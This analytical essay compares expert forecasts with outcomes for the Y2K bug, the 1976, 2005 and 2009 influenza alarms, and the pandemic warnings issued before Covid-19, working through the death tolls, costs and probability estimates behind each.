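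Defenders of the spending replied that the late starters had fewer systems that could fail. The United States had a quarter of the world's computers, and its systems were more closely connected. Quiggin accepted this argument for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He also pointed out that the bug was usually expected to cause the most trouble in countries that still relied on old mainframes. He is right about Italian offices, but the defenders have a better case on power grids and telephone networks. The Senate committee admitted that little was known about how far other countries had automated them, and the bug would not affect a plant that people ran by hand.

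The cooperation centre tried to adjust for this by dividing each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for its number of digital systems. Spending per line ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, with $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Swedish hospitals nevertheless had trouble with kidney dialysis equipment, and Ikea's store cards stopped working in Sweden, while the Senate committee's only entry for Bulgaria is some unavailable internet servers. We would expect this pattern if exposure drove both the spending and the failures, which supports the defenders' argument.

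On these figures Italy did half as much as the United States, but they cover only 1999, when the Americans had already done most of their work. IDC's total of $134 billion comes to about $780 per American telephone line. Italy probably spent roughly an eighth as much per line, since its national effort began so late that nearly all of its spending likely fell in 1999. Quiggin overstated the case when he wrote that European countries had done "little or nothing", but Italy fared no worse with an eighth of the American spending per line, which counts against the view that the full amount was necessary.

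The best reply is that countries without programmes benefited from work done by others. Suppliers corrected their products for every customer, including those in countries with no programme. Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and pushed the countries around them to do the same. In 1996, repairers expected to pay $1 to $2 per line of mainframe code, rising above $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce, but better tools cut the price to a few cents. Early testers also identified which kinds of equipment were safe, so late starters did not have to check them. The International Y2K Cooperation Center called this "leapfrogging".

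Quiggin answered that if Italy could rely on American work, Australia should have done so too. That is a good answer for Australia but not for the world, because somebody had to write the tools and test the equipment first. Comparing countries can show what happens when one country does less while others do a lot, but not what would have happened if everyone had done nothing. Italy's lack of serious disruption therefore does not refute Koskinen's most alarming statement. Quiggin quotes him as saying in January 2000 that if nobody had done anything beyond the work already completed two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end".

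The Senate committee's further explanation was that many countries had started so late that they could only make contingency plans, which worked better than expected. Their companies switched to manual operation, kept extra staff on hand overnight and repaired faults as they appeared. Most foreign repairs were temporary clock rollbacks. This explanation supports Quiggin's argument more than the committee's, because these countries were fixing on failure with some planning beforehand.

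### Small firms and schools

Small firms and schools make a cleaner comparison than countries do, because the prepared and unprepared ones shared the same economy, suppliers and electricity. According to a survey the Senate committee cited, nearly 6 million American small businesses had planned to do nothing. If the bug had closed one in a hundred of them, the roughly 56,000 closures would have been noticed. The only bankruptcy in the committee's list of glitches is that of Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores, which blamed slow sales and the unexpected cost of its Y2K repairs.

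Doctors were among the least prepared. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that over 90 percent of their offices had yet to address the problem. The 50,475 misdated Medicare claims came from only 872 submitters, most of whom had not upgraded their systems. The contractors sent the claims back, which was a manageable disruption in a country with 800,000 doctors.

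Official explanations for why small firms reported few problems were similar to Quiggin's. The President's Council noted in its final report that companies tend not to report problems they fix quickly. In surveys before the date change, over 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public heard about almost none of them. Quiggin read this as evidence that most small firms had successfully used "fix on failure", repairing systems only after they failed. He wrote that unprepared schools had few or no problems when they reopened, but he gave no count.

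A survey from before the date supports him. In December 1999 Anderson reported what Cambridge University had found when its 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges listed and checked their equipment. He treated them as a sample of small and medium-sized businesses. Most of the faulty machines only needed someone to reset the date in January, and in others the wrong date didn't matter. A few had to be scrapped, including scintillation counters, which measure radiation, and some door-entry and alarm systems, but even these had workarounds. For example, a locksmith can replace a failed electronic lock with a metal one in half an hour. Anderson thought most of the mistakes in the returns exaggerated the problem, with one department asking for a new microwave oven, and he concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing.

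This is better evidence than most, because Anderson published his prediction three weeks before the date and had earlier expected worse. But customers could safely do nothing because manufacturers had done the necessary work. Cambridge's large machines, such as the magnetic scanners, would have failed without the manufacturers' software patches.

Preparation may also have reduced the number of small faults. According to the Senate committee, about 5 percent of private firms in Britain, which ran a large national programme, had computer failures, compared with more than 15 percent of small businesses in France. The surveys covered different kinds of firm, which could explain part of the threefold gap.

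### Faults found before the date

Comparing countries afterwards cannot show what repairs prevented, but tests run beforehand can, and Thomas collected examples. Engineers found that Rapier, a British anti-aircraft missile, would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000 in mid-1998, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same with the clocks at a Michigan plant, the security system locked everyone in or out. BP's exploration arm told its consultants that one fault on its oil platforms had justified the whole programme.

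Thomas had earned his living from this work and he chose the cases, but whether a reactor stopped when its clock changed doesn't depend on his judgement. The tests show that some critical systems had faults that would have disabled them, and Quiggin's comparison between countries can't rule that out.

They don't show how much harm would have followed. The reactor shut itself down, as reactors are designed to do when their computers malfunction. Quiggin made the same point about level crossings, whose barriers drop when the power fails. Other faults appeared early enough to repair without any special programme. About 10 percent of Visa's card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Customers began presenting such cards years before 2000, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing them until the terminals were fixed.

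Faults were also rare in the equipment that worried people most. When the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, about 83 used dates and only about three of those had a Y2K fault. Kraft had good reason to test, because a faulty controller can undercook food, but less reason to expect production lines to stop everywhere.

### Critical systems and everything else

The claim that the bug was real and that owners had to repair it in advance holds up for critical systems. An air raid, for example, is too late to discover that a missile won't fire. Quiggin never disputed this, and in *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, he agreed that the repair effort had been a success for programmers running such systems in big organisations. He and Thomas disagree mainly about other systems.

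The evidence is largely against the claim that failures would cascade from one network to another. Thomas himself concluded that systems were less tightly connected than people had feared. Telephone switches failed in parts of Russia and card terminals failed in Britain without causing other failures. Thousands of unrepaired faults on one night might still have overwhelmed the people who had to fix them, and this is the best argument for working in advance. But Gartner, whose warnings were among the most widely quoted, expected the failures to be spread over several years.

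The severity claims were wrong for ordinary systems. Small firms, doctors' offices and schools that did nothing to prepare had only wrong dates and minor inconvenience. The forecasts of serious disruption abroad were also wrong, even after allowing for the help that late starters received. No one knows how much of the $100 billion was therefore unnecessary. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who sat on several Y2K technical committees, told Slate about ten years later that 80 to 90 percent of the money was well spent, while Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted. Neither based his estimate on a count of which repairs mattered.

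The Senate committee judged the spending "justified" on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, which is a fair defence of the decision but doesn't show that the repairs were needed. In an interview published as *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen went further and said the lack of major disruption showed that the work had succeeded. That explanation holds for the systems that engineers tested and found faulty, but not for the millions of small firms that never started preparing.

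Fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. From January 2000 a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women when it estimated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The system had worked perfectly for a decade, and its results still looked plausible. More than 150 women received wrong results, and women who should have been in the high-risk group were told they needed no further tests. The error came to light only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies with Down's syndrome were being born. Britain's Y2K programme, one of the most thorough in the world, had also missed the fault.

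## Influenza alarms of 1976, 2005 and 2009 compared with the deaths that followed

Influenza is a fairer test of experts than Y2K. Nothing serious broke on 1 January 2000, so the Y2K forecasters could err only by being too pessimistic, whereas new influenza strains do cause pandemics, and epidemiologists estimate the deaths afterwards. PCAST's working group wrote in 2009 that such pandemics seem to occur three or four times a century, so the chance in any one year is about 3 or 4 percent.

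### 1976: a vaccine for everyone

The Army found 13 cases of swine flu at Fort Dix, one of them fatal, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it must have been spreading from person to person. Hardly any Americans under 50 had antibodies against it. But an ordinary strain was causing most of the flu in the camp, and searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other bases and abroad found no human case without a link to pigs.

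Some experts relied on theory. On the day the government's laboratory identified the virus, the *New York Times* carried an article by Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, who wrote that pandemics came every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and that the next was due by 1979. Three dates are weak evidence for a cycle, and PCAST's experts did not count 1946 as a pandemic at all. An old strain returned in 1977, but its effects were mild. The next pandemic on PCAST's list came in 2009, 41 years after the 1968 pandemic.

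Most of the official advisers were more cautious than Kilbourne. Neustadt and Fineberg collected private odds from them of 2 to 20 percent, a range that includes the usual 3 or 4 percent and allows for the unusual evidence from the camp. These odds look reasonable, and a winter without a pandemic is little evidence against them. But the advisers gave these figures after the event, and hindsight may have lowered them.

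Officials dropped the odds as they passed the warning up through the government. In his memorandum to his superiors, Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" and reminded them that the 1918 virus had killed more than 400 of every 100,000 Americans. Five days after the advisers met, David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He seems to have doubled the half million American deaths of 1918 because the population had doubled.

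Nobody at the advisers' meeting had explicitly equated a new epidemic with 1918, but Mathews presented one that severe as a certainty. Neustadt and Fineberg pointed out that an adviser might have put the chance of the virus spreading at 2 percent and the chance of its being that severe at another 2 percent, which makes the chance of both 1 in 2,500. Even if each chance were 20 percent, the chance of both would be only 1 in 25.

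Before deciding, President Ford sought more opinions at a meeting with a group of scientists on 24 March. He asked for a show of hands, and everyone raised a hand. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone with private doubts, but apparently nobody came. One of the experts later regretted not telling him that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. Russell Alexander, the advisory committee member who had asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it, was not invited to the meeting.

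Mathews thought the odds would not have changed anything. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that no government could explain to voters afterwards that it had done nothing because the risk was only 2 or 5 percent. He was probably right about the decision to buy the vaccine, but not about the decision to inject people with it.

If the new strain had been as deadly as the 1957 pandemic, which killed about 70,000 of 170 million Americans, it would have killed about 88,000 in the 1976 population of 213 million. A 2 percent chance of such a pandemic meant about 1,750 expected deaths, and a 20 percent chance about 17,500. Vaccinating everyone would have caused about 2,100 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, a few of them fatal. On these figures, mass vaccination was defensible even at 2 percent if the vaccine worked well, but not at one in a million, where the expected deaths fall below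 one. Reuel Stallones was therefore wrong that the odds made no difference, although nobody knew in March how often the vaccine would cause the disorder.

Storing the vaccine until a second outbreak would have avoided nearly all of those cases. Sencer's staff had dismissed the idea because vaccinated people need two weeks to become immune, and air travellers could spread flu across the country in that time. Neustadt and Fineberg replied that only the manufacturers faced a tight deadline, because they had to order eggs to grow the virus in. In *Reflections* they proposed a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Some sceptical state officials told them their states could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months if the virus had reappeared. Two months is a long time in an epidemic, so the argument for storage depends on good surveillance,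 which the government built that year.

Vaccinations began on 1 October 1976 and stopped on 16 December. By then swine flu had killed one soldier, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. A later estimate of one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated implies that the vaccine caused about 400 cases.

### 2005: between 5 and 150 million

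H5N1, a bird flu virus, first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997 and reappeared in 2003. It killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. In September 2005 the United Nations appointed David Nabarro, a British public health expert, to coordinate its response. According to CIDRAP News (2005), he told reporters he was nearly certain a pandemic would come soon and said it could kill 5 to 150 million people. ABC News' *How Many People Could Bird Flu Kill?* quotes him as saying in the same remarks that he was not "at liberty to give you a prediction on numbers".

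The World Health Organization (WHO), from which Nabarro had come, backed away from his estimate the next day. News On 6's *U.N. health agency* (2005) reported that WHO spokesman Dick Thompson said the agency had told countries to prepare for up to 7.4 million deaths. He called that the most reasoned position but added that "you could pick almost any number". Fox News found that scientists' predictions ranged from under 2 million to 360 million deaths.

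Nabarro gave reasons for the range but no calculation. The Irish Times' *Flu pandemic is a question of 'when' not 'if'* reported that he wanted people to prepare for the "worst as well as for the mildest". ABC News' *Expert Predicts 'Perfect Setup' for Avian Flu Pandemic* reported that he also said the world's response would determine which end of the range came true. This anticipates the prevention objection, since he could have credited the response for any low total.

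Both ranges may have been based on past pandemics. The 1957 pandemic killed about 2 million of some 2.9 billion people, and the same share of the 6.5 billion alive in 2005 is 4.5 million. The 1918 pandemic killed 1 to 2 percent of humanity, which would have been 65 to 130 million people in 2005. So Nabarro's range looks like 1957 at the low end and slightly worse than 1918 at the high end, and WHO's range of 2 to 7.4 million is 1957 with a margin on each side. If so, Nabarro and WHO disagreed mainly about whether to plan for another 1918. Neither range was based much on H5N1 itself, because nobody knew how deadly the virus would be once it had changed enough to spread between people.

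More than twenty years later, H5N1 has not caused a pandemic. By 2025 health authorities had confirmed roughly 1,000 human infections since 2003, about half of them fatal. The virus had also spread to dairy cattle in the United States, but it still did not pass easily between people. It remains a plausible source of a pandemic, and its record so far is almost no help in estimating how severe one would be.

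A different influenza virus caused a pandemic within four years, so Nabarro was loosely right that one was coming soon, but he was also lucky. At three or four pandemics a century, the chance of one within five years is 14 to 18 percent, far short of near certainty. His severity range was much too high. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put global deaths at 151,000 to 575,000, according to The National Interest's *America Should Have Learned From 2009's Swine Flu Pandemic*, so even the highest estimate is less than an eighth of Nabarro's minimum. His forecast could be defended on the grounds that he meant bird flu, which has not yet caused a pandemic, but news reports from that week differ on which he meant, so this can't be settled.

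Some of the money that governments spent on H5N1 was useful. The US administration asked Congress for $7.1 billion for antiviral drugs, vaccine stocks and more vaccine factories, and PCAST's experts judged in 2009 that these preparations had left the country unusually well placed to respond. But they also noted that planners had mostly prepared for an extremely severe pandemic, and the next one was mild.

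### 2009: the arithmetic of the "plausible scenario"

By 29 April 2009, 8 of the 148 people with confirmed infections had died, an alarming 5.4 percent. Doctors had mostly tested people who were ill enough to be in hospital, and the rate fell sharply as testing widened. American laboratories had confirmed 43,677 cases by the end of July, but Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009) estimated the true number at 1.8 to 5.7 million in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*. Laboratories had therefore confirmed between one case in 40 and one in 130.

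PCAST's working group had to build its scenario that July on this foundation. Its experts assumed that 30 to 50 percent of about 300 million Americans would catch the virus and that 20 to 40 percent would fall ill, which is 60 to 120 million people. The deaths follow from multiplying by a death rate:

- at the low end, 60 million ill × 0.05 percent = 30,000 deaths;
- at the high end, 120 million ill × 0.075 percent = 90,000 deaths.

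The experts also expected 150,000 to 300,000 patients in intensive care, enough to fill at least half of the country's intensive-care beds at the peak. The table compares the scenario with the later official estimate. *Estimating the burden of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* (2011) produced that estimate by extrapolating from laboratory-confirmed hospital cases and correcting for cases that doctors missed.

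| United States | Scenario for autumn and winter 2009 | Estimate for April 2009 to April 2010 (range) |
|---|---|---|
| People ill | 60–120 million | 60.8 million (43.3–89.3 million) |
| Hospital admissions | 0.9–1.8 million | 274,304 (195,086–402,719) |
| Deaths | 30,000–90,000 | 12,469 (8,868–18,306) |
| Admissions per 1,000 ill | 15 | 4.5 |
| Deaths per 100,000 ill | 50–75 | 21 |

The main error was in the death rate. The scenario's midpoint was 60,000 deaths, nearly five times the later estimate. The projected number of people ill was too high by a factor of about 1.5, and the projected death rate by a factor of more than 3. The true death rate, about 0.02 percent, was below the experts' starting range of 0.05 to 0.2 percent. The projected hospital admission rate was too high by the same factor of 3, probably also because doctors had missed mild cases in the spring.

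The scenario's infection rate of 30 to 50 percent was also too high. Blood tests later showed that about 11 percent of people in Britain and 7.6 percent in the Netherlands had caught the virus, while a study covering 11 countries put the share above 20 percent, according to *Estimating the burden of A(H1N1)pdm09 influenza in Finland during two seasons*. The working group's report was inconsistent too, putting the share that a pandemic strain usually infects at 40 to 60 percent on one page and 50 to 70 percent on the next.

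PCAST did warn that its estimate of deaths "could be off by several-fold". It also described a milder scenario, in which the spring figures had exaggerated the severity because so many mild cases had gone unnoticed. This is almost exactly what happened, but PCAST gave no numbers for that scenario.

A better estimate was possible at the time. *Flu forecast is based on suspect data*, an opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Harold Varmus, who co-chaired the council, named three sources for its death rate. One was the British government's worst case. Another took its upper figure from Mexico, where the rate was far higher than in the United States. The third combined four sets of data, three of which had maximum rates far below the council's minimum.

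The article divided about 550 American deaths by an estimated 2 million infections, which gives a fatality rate of 0.0275 percent. For 60 to 120 million people ill, that rate implies 16,500 to 33,000 deaths, much closer to the actual toll than the scenario was. The method was crude, because doctors miss deaths as well as cases and deaths lag behind infections, so its accuracy was partly luck. James Chin, a former WHO epidemiologist quoted in the article, bet that the season would be no worse than usual, and he was right about the number of deaths.

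### The same expert, four months later

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had served on the working group, was the senior member of the team that published the best estimate made during the pandemic. Their paper, *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009), used two methods because no city could count all its cases.

For its first estimate, the team multiplied the share of sick people who see a doctor, from CDC surveys, by the share of those who go into hospital, from Milwaukee, and the share of hospital patients who die, from New York, then added deaths outside hospital. The result was 0.048 percent, close to the scenario's low end. For the second, the team divided New York's deaths by the number of people who reported a flu-like illness in a telephone survey. This gave 0.007 percent, which was probably too low because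 people report flu too readily. The team judged that the truth was probably between the two, and the later estimate of 0.02 percent falls between them.

*Experts see low swine flu toll* (Stein, 2009) reports that in December Lipsitch expected 10,000 to 15,000 deaths, with a range of 6,000 to 45,000. The official estimate was 12,469. The forecast was excellent, but Lipsitch made it after the second wave had peaked, when most of the deaths had already happened. By then about 15 percent of Americans had fallen ill, whereas in August the experts had allowed for 30 percent or more.

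Vaccination explains little of the gap between the scenario and the outcome. The first doses were due only in mid-October, when the epidemic would peak under the scenario, and deliveries started slowly. The death rate had also been low in the spring, before there was any vaccine.

Britain revised its figures faster. Its "reasonable worst case" was 65,000 deaths in July, and officials cut it to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as they learned more. The official count was 457. The July figure was for planning, so being about 140 times too high doesn't make it a failed forecast. But officials abandoned it within two months, which makes it doubtful that it was a "reasonable" worst case.

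Laboratories worldwide confirmed 18,449 deaths from the 2009 pandemic. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) explained that this count is far too low because few people who die of influenza are ever tested, and many die of a later bacterial infection or a worsened heart condition. The study used death records from countries with about 35 percent of the world's people to estimate excess deaths during the pandemic, then projected the result to the rest of the world, for a total of roughly 200,000. The Americas were hit hard and Europe was largely spared, so Europeans and Mexicans could have disagreed about whether the alarm was justified and both been judging correctly from what they saw. Many of the critics were European, and some blamed the alarm on ties between WHO's advisers and drug makers.

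### How a scenario became a prediction

Journalists often included the council's disclaimer that the scenario was not a prediction, but gave it little prominence. Scientific American's *More than half of U.S. may get H1N1 this fall and winter* quotes it in the second paragraph, under a headline that exceeds the scenario's top figure of 50 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's critic quoted a typical front-page story, which said the virus "could infect half the U.S. population" and cause "as many as 90,000 deaths". Those figures are the upper ends of the scenario's two ranges, and the story left out the lower ends. By December the disclaimer had gone, and Stein wrote that the panel had "predicted" that the virus could kill 30,000 to 90,000 people.

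The experts share the blame. When Stein asked Lipsitch about the August figures, he said they were "the best estimates we could make at the time", which describes a forecast. Varmus had told reporters in August that the pandemic was "going to be fairly serious". A planner could also reasonably infer that a group that chose one range of deaths from a wider one, called it plausible and published it thought that range fairly likely.

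The day after the figures came out, Anne Schuchat, who ran CDC's immunisation and respiratory disease centre, welcomed the report but said of its scenario, "We don't anticipate that this is likely." CIDRAP News reported that Tom Skinner, a CDC spokesman, called it a worst case for planning purposes only. Skinner was wrong, because the council had presented it as a plausible middle case and asked the government to prepare a more severe one too.

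Glen Nowak, who ran CDC's media relations, saw a use for them anyway: "Anything that helps break complacency is a useful tool." This is a poor rule for an agency that will need people to believe its next warning. Michael Fumento, a journalist writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, concluded that the council had meant to cause panic. The council's report contains no evidence of that, and in it the council told the President that the worst fears of the spring had receded. But Nowak's remark made the accusation easier to believe.

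Neustadt and Fineberg's advice had more effect on the council's recommendations than on its numbers. Fineberg sat on the 2009 working group, whose experts said the key error of 1976 was bundling every choice into a single "go" or "no-go" decision. They urged the government to name in advance the signs that should change its plans, such as a rise in the share of patients who needed intensive care. Alexander had asked in 1976 what those signs should be, and his question went unanswered. Naming them would have been useful whichever scenario came true.

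### Counting years of life

The 2009 virus killed younger people than flu usually does. About 87 percent of the Americans it killed were under 65, compared with about 10 percent in an ordinary season. Years of life lost, a measure that counts the years each person would otherwise have lived, gives more weight to deaths at younger ages.

Viboud, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost*, put the average age at death in the 2009 pandemic at 37, compared with 76 for seasonal flu. They estimated that the United States lost 334,000 to 1,973,000 years of life to the pandemic between May and December 2009. The low end is comparable to an ordinary season dominated by H3N2, the more virulent seasonal strain, and the high end to the 1968 pandemic. At about 44 years lost per death, 12,469 deaths come to some 550,000 years.

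Measured in years of life lost, the 2009 pandemic was worse than its death toll suggests. But PCAST's experts had also expected most of the dead to be under 50, so the 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in their scenario imply at least 1.3 million years lost. The scenario therefore exceeds the outcome by the same ratio in years lost as in deaths.

The method of counting deaths matters more than the choice of measure. The usual figure of 36,000 deaths in an American flu season includes heart attacks and strokes brought on by flu, and the virus directly causes only about 9,000 of those deaths. Viboud and colleagues therefore estimated the pandemic's toll both ways, and got 7,500 deaths from pneumonia and influenza alone and 44,100 excess deaths from all causes. The higher figure falls within the scenario's range and would put the pandemic slightly above a normal season, as the working group had forecast.

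Total deaths are a weaker basis than respiratory deaths for estimating the toll of the 2009 pandemic. Simonsen and colleagues could hardly detect the pandemic in total deaths in most countries, so they used respiratory deaths. CDC was still using an estimate of about 12,000 US deaths in its *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017).

*Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality*, a Dutch study, applied one method to both kinds of flu. It found that the 2009 pandemic caused 612 deaths, less than a third of the 1,956 in an average flu season, but 15,845 lost years of life, nearly as many as the seasonal average of 17,908. Seventy-seven children under five died, compared with 16 in an average season.

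## Pandemic warnings before Covid-19 and what the pandemic showed

In 2009 President Obama's advisers planned for a worse pandemic than the one that came, but the panels that reported between 2015 and 2019 did so shortly before a catastrophic one. Covid-19 broke out in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, three months after the last panel reported. It has killed about 22 million people, according to the estimate that Britain's public inquiry uses, which is about three times the 7 million deaths that governments reported. The estimate counts excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years.

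### What the panels warned of

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, led by former senator Joseph Lieberman and former secretary of homeland security Tom Ridge, was only loosely a commission, since its members wrote that they had given the task "to ourselves". In *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), the panel predicted that the United States would "likely be attacked with a biological weapon" at some point and would certainly suffer deadly natural outbreaks. Neither prediction has a date, and the second would have been safe in any decade.

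The panel opened its report with an imaginary congressional hearing, held after terrorists had sprayed Washington with Nipah virus. The virus rarely spreads between people in nature, but the terrorists had altered its genes so that it did. The imagined attack killed 6,053 Americans, whereas Covid-19 killed more than a million. The scenario was only an illustration, but it suggests that the panel thought a terrorist attack would move its readers. By March 2021 the panel had become the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2021), and its members reminded the President that they had called the country "dangerously vulnerable" to biological threats, including a pandemic. They had indeed said this, but the warning was about the country's defences and did not estimate when an attack or pandemic would happen.

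The West African Ebola epidemic prompted two more panels. The Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework for the Future, with the US National Academy of Medicine as its secretariat, was the only one of the three to give probabilities. Its report, *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), estimated that the world was "more likely than not" to see at least one pandemic in the next 100 years, with at least a 20 percent chance of four or more. It also estimated that a severe pandemic would cost roughly $3 trillion, and listed influenza and coronaviruses among the known threats.

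The third panel, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, published *A World at Risk* in September 2019. Its 15 politicians, agency heads and experts described "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world's economy, but they gave no yearly probability for it.

The board took the influenza pandemic of 1918 as its model but did not scale the death toll to today's population. By its own figures, that pandemic killed 2.8 percent of humanity, which would be about 215 million people today. The board's figure of 50 to 80 million deaths therefore implies a pandemic about a quarter to a little over a third as deadly per head as that of 1918.

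### Where the $60 billion a year came from

The 2016 commission's most quoted number was an expected loss of more than $60 billion a year. *Modeling the Economic Threat of Pandemics* (El Turabi and Saynisch, 2016), an appendix to the report, explains the calculation. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, so the model set the chance of a pandemic at 3 percent in every year, regardless of what had happened the year before. Earlier economists had estimated that those three pandemics cost 4.8, 3.1 and 0.7 percent of world output. For each simulated pandemic, the model drew a loss at random from a bell curve fitted to those three numbers and applied it to a world economy of $74 trillion. The expected loss is the average over 10,000 simulated centuries.

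A reader can get the same average in three steps without simulating anything:

- the mean loss is (4.8 + 3.1 + 0.7) ÷ 3, or 2.87 percent of output;
- 2.87 percent of $74 trillion is $2.12 trillion;
- 3 percent of $2.12 trillion is about $64 billion a year.

The simulation adds only the spread around that average, such as a 10 percent chance that losses this century will exceed $120 billion a year. The spread is the least reliable part because it comes from three data points. A bell curve that wide also gives some 4 to 8 percent of pandemics negative losses, or economic gains, unless the modellers discarded those draws.

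El Turabi and Saynisch's figure is higher than the World Bank's $30 billion mostly because it counts milder pandemics, not because it allows for rare extremes, as they thought. The average depends only on the three numbers above. In their data, the 1918 pandemic contributes about $36 billion of the $64 billion, and the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 contribute the other $28 billion. The World Bank's $30 billion is a 1 percent yearly chance multiplied by a $3 trillion loss.

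The National Academy of Medicine commission compared the expected loss of $60 billion a year with the $4.5 billion a year it proposed spending on preparation. The comparison overstates the proposal's benefit, because no programme would prevent every loss. But the spending would pay for itself if it prevented only 7.5 percent of the expected loss, so the commission had a good case that its conclusion held despite the "enormous uncertainties" it admitted in the modelling.

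The commission was oddly cautious about how often pandemics occur. If the yearly chance is 3 percent, the chance of at least one pandemic in a century is 95 percent, and the chance of four or more is about 35 percent. Both of the commission's statements are true on its own model, but a reader of "more likely than not" would have inferred a much lower chance than 95 percent.

*Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, a study that used Israeli data, had already assumed one pandemic every 33 years, or about 3 percent a year, and British officials gave their health minister the same figure in 2018. All of these estimates came from dividing the same three pandemics by the same hundred years, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

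The commission's estimate of 3 percent a year was still reasonable. The British inquiry lists five respiratory pandemics that killed at least a million people between 1889 and 2019. That is nearly 4 percent a year, though starting and ending the count with a pandemic makes the rate slightly too high. Covid-19 began within four years of the commission's report. The chance of a pandemic in that time was 11 percent if the yearly risk was 3 percent and 4 percent if it was 1 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 1 in favour of the commission's figure.

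### Deaths and costs beside the warnings

| | Panels' figure | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50–80 million, for something like 1918 | About 22 million |
| Share of humanity killed | 0.6–1.0% | 0.3% |
| Output lost in the first year | Up to 4.8% | About 6% |
| Total cost | $6 trillion in a century | $13.8 trillion by 2024 |

In January 2020, economists at the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 percent that year, but it shrank by about 3 percent. Two years later, they estimated that Covid-19 would reduce world output by a total of $13.8 trillion through 2024.

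Covid-19 killed about a tenth as large a share of the world's population as the 1918 pandemic, but it cost more in its first year than the panels expected from a repeat of 1918. The severity claims were therefore too high for deaths, on the board's scenario, and too low for economic losses. El Turabi and Saynisch had warned that they counted only first-year losses and that the damage would probably last three or four years, so they were right that their estimate would be too low.

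The 2016 commission had also identified the reason, arguing that most of the cost of a pandemic comes from people trying to avoid infection and not from the deaths. Its example was severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that killed fewer than 800 people in 2002–03 and cost more than $40 billion. The argument was good, but the cost estimates the commission borrowed did not allow for governments ordering most of the population to stay at home. Nobody can say how much of the $13.8 trillion came from those orders and how much from people who would have stayed at home anyway.

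### Four centuries of epidemics

Three pandemics are too few to estimate a probability well, but a longer record offers a check. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected 395 epidemics of many diseases between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and modern drugs cut short many later epidemics, and they wanted to know how diseases behave untreated. They counted overlapping outbreaks of the same disease as one epidemic.

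For each epidemic with a known death toll, they calculated an intensity by dividing the number of deaths by the epidemic's length in years and by the world's population at the time. The upper end of the curve they fitted to these intensities is a power law with an exponent of −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. If intensities followed a bell curve, an epidemic ten times the usual size would practically never happen.

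The curve describes how intense an epidemic will be once it starts, so the team also needed the rate at which epidemics start, which varied ninefold over the centuries. If the chance that one epidemic stays below some intensity is *P*, the chance that all *n* epidemics in a year stay below it is *Pⁿ*. The team calculated this chance for each of the last 20 years, using the number of epidemics recorded that year, and averaged the results. Subtracting the average from one gives the current yearly chance of an epidemic at least that intense.

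For Covid-19, the paper uses 2.5 million deaths a year, or 0.33 per thousand people. It estimates that an epidemic at least that intense should occur once in 59 years on average, a yearly probability of about 1.7 percent. Because lockdowns and contact tracing had held deaths down, the paper also includes a second estimate. Modelling for some countries suggested that an uncontrolled epidemic could have killed eight times as many people, and one of that size should occur once in 209 years, a yearly probability of about 0.5 percent. The paper's widely quoted 38 percent chance of seeing such an event in a lifetime uses this second estimate and a 100-year lifetime.

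The first estimate is too high for an epidemic as deadly as Covid-19 was, because the 2.5 million counts only reported deaths. If 22 million people died over about three years, the yearly toll was nearly three times as large. Scaling the estimate by the same power law gives roughly one such epidemic in 120 years, or a 0.8 percent chance a year. The eightfold factor may be too high or too low, since the team applied a figure from a few countries to the whole world.

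This is consistent with the panels' 3 percent, which covers any influenza pandemic, including mild ones like that of 1968. At 3 percent a year, the chance of a pandemic within 30 years is 60 percent, so anyone who called a pandemic likely within decades was right. The chance of one as bad as Covid-19 in the same period is about 40 percent at 1.7 percent a year and 21 percent at 0.8 percent. The panels could therefore have called a severe respiratory pandemic a serious possibility within a generation, but likely only over a longer period, so Covid-19 arriving as soon as it did was partly bad luck.

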